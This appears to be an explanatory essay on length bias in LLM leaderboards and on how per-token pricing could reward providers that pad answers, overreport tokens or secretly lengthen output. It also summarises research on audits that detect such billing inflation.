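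The table also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of length and formatting. Adjusting for formatting alone helped Claude 3 Opus far more than adjusting for length alone, even though length has the larger coefficient. Long answers tend to have more lists and headers, so when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Each coefficient can include the effects of correlated features that the regression omits, including quality.

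Newer models moved similarly in Scale AI's ranking when the company adjusted for length alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th, while Claude Opus 4 rose from 6th to 3rd.

LMSYS introduced style control as an extra view of the ranking. It seems to have become the default by August 2025, when Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that, as an exception, the ranking for models that search the web would go back to the ordinary formula because style affected those votes differently. That summer, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time, so voters had not obviously tired of long answers.

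In 2026, Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and LLM Reference describes the style-controlled text ranking as the default view. The rankings for web development, images and video have only one version. Arena has continued to add corrections for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and it adjusted them for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left and for the advantage held by models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

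### What if the longer answer is better?

The main objection to length control is that thorough answers are usually longer than careless ones. Step-by-step working on a reasoning question, for example, makes an answer both longer and better. When the thorough answer wins, a regression based only on lengths and votes attributes part of the win to length and discounts it. Reward models have the same problem. LMSYS acknowledged the difficulty in its first post and said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which could separate the effect of length from that of quality.

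*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that content matters more than raw length. The researchers asked GPT-4 to judge its own ordinary answers against altered ones. When they repeated an answer three times, the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly. Answers to a request for comprehensive coverage beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that longer answers do better mainly because they contain more information.

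An LLM judge can still reward unnecessary information. In one example, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 575 words, while human raters chose a much shorter one.

Hu and colleagues then compared three versions of GPT-4's answers with the usual baseline and asked human raters to vote as well:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human raters | Raw AlpacaEval | Length-controlled |
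|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw score is closer to the human votes in every row. People preferred the third version two times out of three, but the length-controlled score shows no improvement. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that correcting for length after the fact is unreliable.

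That goes too far, because the two numbers measure different things. The raters voted on answers at their original lengths, so their votes include any bias they have toward length. The controlled score estimates how GPT-4 would judge answers of equal length. The two would differ whether the raters were right to prefer the longer answers or were merely impressed by their length. Finding out which requires comparing answers that are actually about the same length.

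### Comparing answers of similar length

For their AdapAlpaca benchmark, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range, so there is no need to estimate a length effect and subtract it.

Against these references, human raters preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 58.9% of the time, down from 66.7% against the usual baseline. Roughly half of their lead over an even split therefore remained when the lengths were similar. The regression had put that version at 49.4%, which suggests that it removed some real quality along with the bias. GPT-4's preference rates were within about a percentage point of the human ones for all three versions.

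The same method can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gain from preference training comes from length. Hu and colleagues tested the open Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. The largest model's answers grew from 184 words to 267, and its win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 8.3 points, or by 7.0 points against references of similar length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. By this measure, length accounted for between a sixth and a third of the improvement, and the rest came from other changes in the answers that raised GPT-4's ratings.

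Matching also has problems. A 200-word range is wide enough that a 20-word answer may be compared with a 190-word reference, which could be why the concise answers still won only 29.6% of human votes. The references may also differ in quality because GPT-4 wrote them to a word count. If it had to stretch a simple answer to 500 words, the reference will contain padding and be easier to beat. This could explain some of the remaining lead in the human votes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting an answer to a set length can change its quality.

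Neither approach determines how much a thorough answer should gain from its length. Publishing both rankings, as Arena does, is a sensible compromise because readers can see which models depend on style. Customers who pay by the token have more reason to look at the controlled ranking, since the uncontrolled one rewards text that raises their bill.

### What the adjustments leave alone

Models can still win votes through features that the regressions omit. AlpacaEval corrects only for length. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that differed only in whether they contained emojis, it chose the version with emojis 87% of the time, and it favored links just as strongly. Arena's four features don't include tone, though LMArena tried adding one for sentiment in April 2025 after noticing that recent models were more emotionally expressive than earlier ones.

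The adjustment for length also misses hidden reasoning, because the features that LMSYS listed describe the answer that voters read. Many of the leading entries in October 2026 ran at a "high" or "max" reasoning setting, and a lab can enter its model at the most expensive setting without losing anything in the adjustment. The longer wait might even help the model's ranking. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay for careful thought, although it warned that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Its ranking now adjusts for loading time. With that adjustment alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th.

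The corrections also change the rankings but not the votes. When LMArena released 140,000 conversations in July 2025, it included the winner of each comparison and the token and formatting counts needed to correct for style. A lab that trains on those votes without using the counts will teach its model the voters' preference for length, even if length no longer raises a model's public ranking.

Even a perfect length correction wouldn't penalise padding. Suppose two models give the same useful content, but one adds 200 needless tokens to every answer. A ranking that removes the effect of length exactly will score them as equals, even though the wordy model costs its users more and its answers take longer to read. Length control can remove a lab's reason to pad answers for the leaderboard, but it doesn't give the lab a reason to trim them. For that, evaluators would have to judge whether each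 answer was longer than the question required, as Borisov and colleagues did with their minimal answers.

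## When does a longer answer earn the provider more?

A customer on a metered plan pays for every unnecessary sentence. Whether the provider profits depends on what the sentence costs to generate and whether customers respond by asking fewer questions.

### The profit on padding

A provider's profit from output tokens is

profit = (p − c) × n × Q(n)

where p is the price of a token, c is the cost of generating it, n is the average length of an answer, and Q(n) is the number of queries customers send when answers are that long. Q may fall as n rises, because long answers take time to read and add to the bill.

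To see when padding pays, take the derivative with respect to n:

(p − c) × (Q(n) + n × Q′(n))

If p is greater than c, this is positive whenever −n × Q′(n) / Q(n) is less than 1. That ratio is the percentage of queries the provider loses when answers get 1% longer. So a longer answer earns the provider more as long as a 1% increase in length loses less than 1% of queries.

Suppose a provider charges $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5, and spends $10 to generate them. (The $10 is only an illustration.) It sells a million answers, and their average length grows from 300 tokens to 360 without making them any more useful:

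| | 300 tokens | 360 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7,500 | $9,000 |
| Cost | $3,000 | $3,600 |
| Profit | $4,500 | $5,400 |

The provider earns $900 more if customers send as many queries as before, and earns less than before if queries fall by more than 16.7%. That threshold doesn't depend on p or c, because the margin per token doesn't change.

Few customers would abandon a useful model over 60 extra tokens, but the provider also loses the profit on input tokens with each lost query. If each query includes 2,000 input tokens, which sell for $5 per million and cost $2 per million to process, the provider earns 0.6 cents per query on input and 0.45 cents on output. Padding raises the total from 1.05 cents to 1.14, so a 7.9% fall in queries would cancel the gain. Padding is therefore risky when customers send long documents and get short answers.

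A simpler way to charge more is to keep answers at 300 tokens and raise the price from $25 to $30. Customers pay the same $9,000 as they would for the padded answers, but the provider's profit is $6,000 instead of $5,400 because it doesn't have to generate the extra 60 million tokens. Padding is the better choice only if customers react less to a longer answer than to a higher price. That could easily be true, since prices are public and easy to compare, while customers have to measure token counts themselves.

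### Flat plans and full data centres

On a flat plan, such as a monthly subscription, the same padding costs the provider $600 and earns nothing. A company that sold only unlimited subscriptions would save money by making its models concise.

Most subscriptions have limits, though. Claude's individual plans run from $20 to $200 a month and differ mainly in how much computing the customer can use, according to *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a TSE article on research by Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics. If a subscriber never reaches the limit, padding only costs the provider money. A subscriber who always reaches it uses the same number of tokens with or without padding, but gets fewer answers when they are padded. Some of those people will upgrade. Moving from the $20 plan to the $100 plan brings in another $80 a month, so eight upgrades would more than cover the $600, before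 counting the cost of the extra use.

The incentive on metered plans can also disappear if the provider has no spare computing capacity. For example, a provider that can generate 300 million tokens a day, and has customers for all of them, can sell a million answers of 300 tokens or about 833,000 answers of 360 tokens. Either way it takes in $7,500, because each padded token displaces one that would have sold at the same price. With the longer answers, it also turns away about 167,000 queries and loses whatever it would have earned on their input.

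The incentive is stronger than in the first example when the provider has idle capacity. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, explain that Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so its near-term costs are largely fixed. They compare this to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, c is close to zero for an extra token, and the 60 million padded tokens earn the provider nearly the full $1,500.

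Anthropic seems to have been short of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, which was the main reason it went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss. Some of that computing may have gone to training models rather than answering customers. But to the extent that Anthropic bought it to meet demand, padded answers would have been unusually expensive to produce.

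This could change quickly. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time while the company's computing commitments remain. If demand fell, Anthropic would have a lot of unused capacity that it had already paid for, and padding would be most tempting then. Outsiders would have trouble telling how much capacity was unused, because Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its planned stock market listing, doesn't give the share of contracted capacity in use.

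### How much of the business is metered?

Businesses increasingly pay for AI by use. Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan charges $20 per seat per month plus usage at the same per-token rates that developers pay, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes a shift toward usage-based sales and expects Anthropic to drop subscriptions eventually.

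Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered usage. Sacra reports that in the first nine months of 2026, consumption-based sales brought in $26.3 billion (79% of revenue) and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion (21%). The metered figure includes some services billed by the hour rather than by the token. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparable breakdown. Its metered share is probably lower, because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and many of them are on free or subscription plans, but this is a guess.

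A lab usually sells the same model on both kinds of plan. If a share m of its output tokens goes to metered customers, an extra token across the board earns m × p on average and costs c. Padding therefore pays only if

m > c / p

With the earlier numbers, that is 10/25, or 40%. Anthropic's 79% can't be compared directly with this figure because it is a share of revenue, and subscribers may get many more tokens for each dollar. If metered customers pay $25 per million tokens and subscribers' fees work out at $10, metered customers account for 60% of tokens. If subscribers' fees work out at only $4, the metered share is 38%, and padding loses money overall. Anthropic's filing gives neither token volumes nor revenue per token, as Strauss and O'Reilly complain, so investors can't do this calculation with real numbers.

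Managers may also care about revenue for its own sake, especially before a stock market listing. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews column on how Anthropic calculates its "run-rate revenue", an estimate of annual sales at the current pace. The company reportedly multiplies the last 28 days of consumption sales by 13 and adds 12 times the monthly subscription income. If the provider in the example sold a million answers a day, padding them would add $1,500 a day to sales and, after 28 days, $546,000 to the run rate. The run rate would rise even if the provider lost money on the extra tokens.

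### A market where providers choose how much to generate

The profit formula treats the loss of customers as given. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, January 2026) models where those customers go. Test-time compute is the computation a model does while answering, including reasoning tokens and extra attempts at an answer that the user never sees.

In their model, several providers compete for one type of task, and each chooses a level of computation, θ. More computation never lowers the quality of the answer, but it raises both the provider's cost and the user's price, and the price always rises by more than the cost. With quality expressed in dollars, the two sides get:

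- user's value = quality(θ) − price(θ)
- provider's profit = market share × (price(θ) − cost(θ))

In the simplest version, every user picks the provider that offers the most value. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that the market settles into a stable outcome in which the provider that can offer the best deal wins all the users. That provider uses as much computation as it can while still beating the best deal any rival could offer.

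In their introductory example, two providers can each run in a low or a high mode. Both charge 25% above cost, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

| | Provider 1, low | Provider 1, high | Provider 2, low | Provider 2, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Cost | $0.25 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $10.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 | $0.63 | $12.50 |
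| User's value | $1.09 | $0.55 | $0.38 | −$10.60 |
| Provider's profit if chosen | $0.06 | $0.25 | $0.13 | $2.50 |
| User's value plus profit | $1.15 | $0.80 | $0.50 | −$8.10 |

Provider 1 wins the user in either mode, so it chooses the high mode and earns 25 cents instead of 6. The user is 54 cents worse off, and together they lose 35 cents. If Provider 2 could offer the user more than 55 cents of value, Provider 1 would have to return to the low mode. So competition limits the excess only as much as the next-best rival's offer requires.

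The user in this example knows what each provider offers and still pays for computation that isn't worth its cost. The extra computation improves accuracy, but the improvement is worth 40 cents and costs 75.

But the result depends on the fixed markup. Provider 1 could stay in the low mode and charge $0.85, which would leave the user with the same 55 cents of value and earn the provider 60 cents of profit instead of 25. A provider that can set its price freely therefore has no reason to waste computation on a customer who sees the whole bill. In practice, a lab usually sets one price per token for every kind of task, and raising it would lose customers on the tasks where rivals are strong. The lab has more flexibility to vary the amount of reasoning by task, so the result may still apply to real labs.

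Artola Velasco and colleagues then simulated markets using measurements from small open models on grade-school mathematics problems. In one market, nine models without long reasoning competed by generating several answers to each problem and submitting the one a reward model scored highest. At the stable outcome, the combined benefit to users and providers was 16% below the best achievable. In a market of three reasoning models, the loss was about 0.6%.

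The smaller figure comes from the case closer to ordinary padding, but the experiment gave those models little room to pad. The researchers couldn't control how long those models reasoned, so they sorted each model's existing outputs into five groups by length. Neither figure is an estimate of waste in the real market.

### Paying for results

To remove the incentive, Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction. Each provider bids a quality and a price for a task. A platform awards the task to the bidder that offers the most value, and the user pays

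payment = winner's quality − value offered by the runner-up

The price a provider bids affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so it does best by bidding its true cost and choosing the computation that creates the most value after costs. In the example above, both providers would bid their low modes, Provider 1 at $0.25 and Provider 2 at $0.50. Provider 1 wins, and the user pays $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90.

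The waste is gone, but all of the benefit goes to Provider 1, whose profit rises from 25 cents to 65. The user gets 50 cents of value, 5 cents less than before. Users did better in the simulations. In the nine-model market, the auction cut attempts per problem from 16 to 2 and the price from $1.20 to $0.32 per thousand queries, and users' value rose by 29%. The platform would need to check answer quality, which is feasible for code with tests but much harder for a legal memo. Bidders might also collude.

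A fixed fee combined with a lower token price would be easier to introduce. TSE notes that the efficient price of a token equals the cost of processing one more. At that price, padding earns nothing because p − c is zero. In the worked case, the provider could charge a fixed fee of $4,500 plus $10 per million tokens, and its profit would be $4,500 at any length. Unlike a flat plan, this wouldn't reduce the provider's profit when a customer needed a long answer.

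### When a lab and a cloud company split the bill

Labs often run their models on a cloud company's computers, and the two may disagree about how long answers should be. In *Who Pays for Thinking?* (October 2026), Feng and Stiller model an arrangement in which users pay the lab, the lab pays the cloud company, and the cloud company bears the cost of running the model. They work out who gains from extra computation under three kinds of contract.

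Take the 60 million padded tokens again. On a metered plan they add $1,500 to users' bills, and they cost the cloud company $600 to generate. Suppose the lab either hands over half its revenue, pays a fixed fee for capacity, or rents by the hour and owes another $800 for the extra time. Feng and Stiller's formulas then give these changes in profit:

| Lab's payment to the cloud company | Metered plan: lab | Metered plan: cloud | Flat plan: lab | Flat plan: cloud |
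|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of revenue | +$750 | +$150 | $0 | −$600 |
| Fixed fee | +$1,500 | −$600 | $0 | −$600 |
| By the hour | +$700 | +$200 | −$800 | +$200 |

If the lab pays the cloud company a fixed fee and charges users by the token, the lab gains from padding and the cloud company pays for the extra computing. If the lab rents computing by the hour and charges users a flat price, the cloud company gains and the lab pays. Under revenue sharing with per-token pricing, both gain if the cloud company's share is above 40%. At 30%, the cloud company would receive $450 for work that costs $600.

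Which company controls the settings matters as much as the price the user sees. A lab on a fixed fee would want long reasoning by default, while a cloud company that managed the same model would want to shorten it.

Cloud companies also resell models, a case Feng and Stiller don't cover. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a marketplace runs the model and takes a percentage of each sale, the revenue-sharing row is the closest match. But Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each company, so it isn't possible to say whether any of them gains from longer output.

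Feng and Stiller also measured costs by having open models attempt 106 programming tasks either once or eight times each. When the hardware handled one task at a time, making eight attempts multiplied the metered bill by 7.7 to 8.7 but the cost by only 1.3 to 2.0, because the hardware could generate all eight together. The profit on additional tokens can therefore be much larger than the average margin suggests. This may not apply to a single long answer, because a model generates its tokens one after another.

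The extra attempts were sometimes worth having. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, they produced 19 more correct programs and 8 more incorrect ones. If a wrong program costs the user $1 and waiting costs nothing, the eight attempts are worth paying for when a correct program is worth more than about 52 cents. When the lab and cloud company split revenue equally, metered pricing led to eight attempts and a fixed price led to one. A fixed price removes the incentive to pad but creates an incentive to stop too early. A user who values a correct program at $2 would be better served by the metered plan, while one who values it at 45 cents would be paying for too much computation.

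### Can customers tell how much they needed?

Economists call a service a credence good when its buyers can't judge how much of it they needed, even afterward. In car repair, a standard example, a driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed all the new parts. Feng and Stiller note that sellers of such services have an incentive to change what they provide or how they bill for it.

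A provider can pad its output when it charges per token, skimp on reasoning when it charges a flat fee, or misreport the token count, which is a separate problem from padding. A mechanic can similarly do unnecessary work, do too little, or charge for work that was never done.

Visible padding is only partly a credence good, because anyone who reads "Great question!" can see that it is unnecessary. But the reader often isn't the one paying. Employers pay under $75 a month on average for each office worker on Claude's Enterprise plan who doesn't write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). If a tenth of that went to padding, the employer would lose less than $7.50 a month per worker, and the worker would have little reason to complain. In automated systems, often no person reads the output.

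Hidden reasoning is much closer to the mechanic's case. The customer sees only the answer and the bill, and a high bill could mean that the problem was hard or that the model used more tokens than it needed.

Customers can run their own tests. In *The Price of Thinking*, for example, Moon (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 competition mathematics problems, sending each one five times with reasoning effort set to high and five times with no setting, for a total of about $23. Calls set to high cost 8.0 cents on average and were 92.7% accurate, while calls with no setting cost 7.0 cents and were 91.3% accurate. The difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

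According to Anthropic's documentation, leaving the setting out also means high effort, so a customer would have expected the two to cost the same. The difference of about one cent had a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.0 cents, so it probably wasn't chance. But Moon always queued the high-effort call first, and the order may have contributed. Almost any company could afford to repeat the test, but it doesn't explain the difference. It also compares only the settings Anthropic offers, so it can't show whether Sonnet 5 could have solved the same problems with half the tokens if Anthropic had trained it differently.

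### Does competition discipline length?

If customers can easily switch to a more concise model, Q(n) should fall steeply as answers get longer. Customers have more choice than they used to. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026. Over the same period, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration that reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 4,558 to 2,086.

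Much of this competition has been over the price per token. Du finds that prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.6 years for mid-priced ones, though these are rough estimates because prices varied widely around the trend. Prices for the most expensive models showed no clear trend. Anthropic estimates that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra.

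However, a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on the same tasks and compared their rankings by listed price and actual cost. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, the model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons, or 22%. The revised version added agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps, and the figure rose to 32%. Moon reports that this version made 336 comparisons.

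In one of the reversals in the first version, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had lower listed prices than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but cost more to run. Chen and colleagues add the input and output prices per million tokens, which gives $3.50 for Gemini and $15.75 for GPT-5.2. Across all the tasks, Gemini cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527. On one problem about lottery odds, both gave the correct answer with nearly identical working, but Gemini used 12,335 output tokens and GPT-5.2 used 1,023. Gemini's answer therefore cost about 3.7 cents and GPT-5.2's about 1.4 cents.

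Reasoning tokens caused most of the reversals. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs as if reasoning were free, reversals fell by 70%. Reversals were least common on open-ended chat, at 11% of comparisons, and most common on the recall questions of MMLU-Pro, at 32%. Customers can't easily predict what a query will cost, since the amount of reasoning varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when a model answered the same question again.

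The study shows that customers who choose a model by its listed price will often fail to avoid a wordy one. With customers like that, padding answers is safer for a provider than raising its price, which is when padding pays. The study doesn't show that any provider padded its output on purpose. It also treats cost separately from quality, so a model that used more tokens might have given better answers.

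Large customers are more likely to notice when they are paying for padding. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, together accounting for 74% of its revenue. If a sixth of such a customer's bill went on padding, as in the worked case, switching to a more concise model would save it at least $16,000 a year. Many companies already use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out, according to Sacra.

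Anthropic now also competes on the cost of a finished task. In its S-1, it told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had reduced customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, as Rijo reports. Opus 5 cost $25 per million output tokens and Opus 5.5 costs $20, with a proportional cut for input, so the lower price alone would save 20%. To save 40%, customers must also have used about 25% fewer tokens per task, since 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Anthropic may have calculated the figure in some other way, for example by including discounts for reused input. But if the list prices are the right comparison, Anthropic earns less per task from Opus 5.5 because it charges less per token and the model uses fewer tokens.

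The gap between open and closed models also fits poorly with the idea that selling tokens makes models wordy. Nous Research found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. The extra tokens sometimes cancelled out their lower price per token. Developers usually earn nothing when others run their open models, so if revenue from selling tokens were the main influence on length, the closed models should have been wordier. However, closed labs also have a reason to keep answers short, because they serve many subscribers, and each extra token for a subscriber costs the lab money.

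## Can a seller inflate the bill, and has any been caught?

A dishonest seller can raise a metered bill by reporting tokens the model never generated, or by secretly making the model write more. A false count leaves the answer unchanged, so an auditor can compare the count with the text. If the model wrote more, the count is accurate, and the auditor has to show that the answer would otherwise have been shorter.

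Experiments on open models show that both are feasible. There is much less evidence about real sellers, and it concerns resellers, which sell access to the labs' models through their own services.

### Reporting tokens the model never generated

"Damascus" can be two tokens or four because a tokenizer's vocabulary contains short pieces as well as long ones, down to single characters. Almost any text can therefore be split in many ways, and the customer can't see which split the model used. Artola Velasco and colleagues, who presented their analysis at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, write the provider's profit on an answer as

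profit = price of the reported tokens − cost of generating the real tokens − cost of preparing the report

A false report can cost almost nothing to prepare, so nearly all of the extra revenue is profit. At the earlier price of $25 per million tokens and generation cost of $10, the provider makes $15 on a million padded tokens and $25 on a million invented ones. But the reported tokens can't outnumber the characters in the text, so at four characters per token, a false count can at most quadruple the charge for the visible answer.

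Competition could make overreporting tokens more attractive. Suppose an honest provider charges $25 per million tokens and a dishonest rival offers the same model for $20. If the rival reports 500 tokens for every 400 it generates, both collect 1 cent for the same 400-token answer. The rival looks 20% cheaper and wins customers from the honest provider.

Customers would have better grounds to object if providers had to disclose the probability the model gave each possible token. Services commonly restrict the model at each step to the more likely tokens, so a report that includes a token outside that set must be false. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the split with the most tokens that would pass this check is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

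But a provider can profit without finding the longest split. With a quick approximate method, the researchers could overcharge users of a small Llama model by up to 11.2% when the permitted candidates covered 99% of the probability. The maximum fell to 1.8% at 95% and 0.28% at 90%. The method worked at settings that make a model's choices more random than usual, such as those for creative writing. A provider of a closed model could also disclose false probabilities, or publish a different tokenizer from the one it uses.

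A provider that did any of this would break its own terms of service and risk its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that carmakers falsified emissions data despite similar risks, and that many smaller companies selling model access have less reputation to lose. Their argument is a fair reason to check the bills, but it isn't evidence of fraud.

### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging for characters instead of tokens. If a pricing scheme charges more for one way of splitting a text into tokens than for another, a provider whose model used the cheaper split would gain by reporting the more expensive one. To remove that incentive, a scheme must charge the same for every split of the same text, as charging by character does.

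Among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that price text by its characters remove the incentive to misreport how the text was split. One possible split is into single characters, so the price of "Dam" must equal the prices of "D", "a" and "m" added together. The total then depends only on which characters the text contains, or only on how many there are if every character has the same price.

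To keep its average profit margin, a provider can multiply its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At $25 per million tokens and a quarter of a token per character, that gives $6.25 per million characters. The cost of an answer still depends on tokens, however, so the profit now varies from text to text:

| Characters per token | Revenue per million tokens generated | Cost | Profit |
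|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $31.25 | $10 | $21.25 |
| 4 | $25.00 | $10 | $15.00 |
| 2 | $12.50 | $10 | $2.50 |
| 1.5 | $9.38 | $10 | −$0.62 |

Artola Velasco and colleagues tested the conversion on answers to 600 prompts in several languages. With the small Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable, depending on the provider's original margin. The losses came from answers with few characters per token, such as those in languages other than English.

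Speakers of those languages would gain from the change, because tokenizers tend to split their text into more pieces, and under per-token pricing these speakers pay more for the same number of characters. Artola Velasco and colleagues call partly correcting this unfairness a side benefit. Their proof also allows different prices for different characters, so a provider could charge more for a Bangla letter than for a Latin one and still have no reason to lie. That would protect the provider's margin but bring back much of the disparity.

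Charging by the character would also reward providers for using tokenizers that fit more text into each token. Under per-token pricing, a tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens raises the bill, even when the lab announces the change.

The proposal does nothing about padding, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, because a wordier model also writes more characters. It would also be hard to apply to hidden reasoning, since customers can't count characters they can't see.

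### How an auditor could catch a false count

If providers keep charging by the token, someone has to check the counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), from the same group, describes a statistical test for an auditor who can see the probabilities the model gives each token.

The auditor sends a prompt and receives a text with a reported token count. Even an honest count can be unusual, because a model occasionally writes a word in an unusual split. The auditor therefore uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would use on average to write exactly that text. The evidence from answer i is

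Eᵢ = reported count − estimated average count

The auditor combines the evidence in a running score M, which starts at 1:

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λ × Eᵢ)

Here λ sets how strongly each answer moves the score. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20.

With an honest provider, E averages zero, so the expected score stays at 1 however many answers the auditor checks. If λ is small enough, the score also can't go below zero. At most 5% of honest providers can therefore ever reach 20, since a larger share would push the average above 1 (5% of 20 is 1). The auditor can check the score after every answer and stop as soon as it reaches 20, without raising the risk of a false accusation above 5%.

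If a provider is dishonest, the score tends to grow exponentially. Velasco and colleagues used λ = 0.07 for the small Llama model. If every answer had exactly one invented token, the score would grow by 7% each time and pass 20 after 45 answers. With three invented tokens per answer, it would pass 20 after 16 answers. Real evidence is noisier, and in their simulations the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It never flagged an honest provider in 150 audits for each of three models.

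A provider could try to avoid detection by lying less often, but it would then overcharge less. Becoming honest when an audit begins would not help either, because the auditor can use answers and token counts that customers saved earlier.

Access is the harder problem, because anyone can obtain an open model's probabilities, but a lab would have to grant access to a closed model's. Artola Velasco and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, which lets market surveillance authorities see the source code of high-risk AI systems when other checks have proved insufficient. But as they note, the Act is mainly about safety and fundamental rights, so it is a weak basis for auditing bills. The tests also used simulated providers, so the results show that the audit can work, but not whether any real company inflates its bills.

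When a provider hides a model's reasoning, auditors have no text to check the token count against. *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can defeat audits that rely on evidence it supplies.

### Making the model write more

A provider can inflate the bill without falsifying the token count by making the model write more. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (September 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China tested how much a provider could inflate output this way. They tried five hidden interventions on four open-weight models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. The interventions acted at different points between the user's question and the model's answer, and one changed the model itself.

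Each intervention lengthened the average answer on every model, by a factor of 10.2 to 720. For comparison, the researchers applied the false-count method of Artola Velasco and colleagues to the same answers, and it raised the reported count by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5.

These multiples are so large partly because the original answers were tiny. The questions were multiple choice, and without interference the models averaged between 4 and 28 tokens:

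| Model | Ordinary answer (tokens) | Smallest average after an intervention | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 266 | 2,208 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 28 | 290 | 2,037 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 169 | 2,909 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 | 220 | 1,901 |

The smallest increase, for Qwen3-14B, was 165 tokens, which would lengthen a 300-token answer by 55%. The experiment didn't test whether the same interventions would lengthen an already detailed answer by more than that.

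Accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points on average, but the change ranged from a gain of 1.9 points for one intervention to a loss of 6.5 for another. In the worst single case, Qwen3-32B fell from 83.0% to 67.6%, a drop that a regular customer might well notice.

Customers might also notice an unnatural style. In samples of the answers, GPT-5.6 rated as natural 98.5% of the ordinary answers and 97% of those from each of the two least conspicuous interventions. For the intervention that added the most text, the figure was only 25%, because many answers were repetitive or followed a template. A provider that wanted to avoid attention would therefore have to inflate its answers less. Even so, these experiments leave little doubt that a provider could lengthen short answers considerably without making most of them wrong or strange.

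### An audit that needs only the answers

A customer who gets a 300-token answer doesn't know how long it would have been without interference from the seller. Chen and colleagues found a way to test for inflation without knowing that length.

Lengthening had diminishing returns. At each step, a model either writes another token or stops. The first intervention made stopping much less likely, but strengthening it or adding another usually had far less effect. In 19 of the 20 possible ordered pairs, the second intervention added less length on average than it did alone.

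The auditor can use this by asking for more detail. An ordinary short answer should grow a lot when the user asks the model to set out its reasoning, while an answer that the provider has already lengthened should grow less. The audit sends each of 20 multiple-choice questions twice, once unchanged and once with such a request, and scores the difference:

| Tokens without the request | Tokens with the request | Change | Score |
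|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | More than 60% longer | 0 |
| 300 | 400 | Longer, but by 60% or less | 1 |
| 300 | 280 | No longer | 2 |

It then adds the three highest scores, giving a total between 0 and 6, and flags the service if the total is at least 3. Using only the highest scores helps catch a provider that lengthens only some answers.

The audit takes 40 calls and doesn't require the provider's cooperation or a copy of the model. It is also hard to evade, because a provider that recognised the request for more detail and stopped interfering with that answer would make the difference between the two lengths even smaller. To avoid detection, it would have to recognise the unchanged question, which looks like any other customer's.

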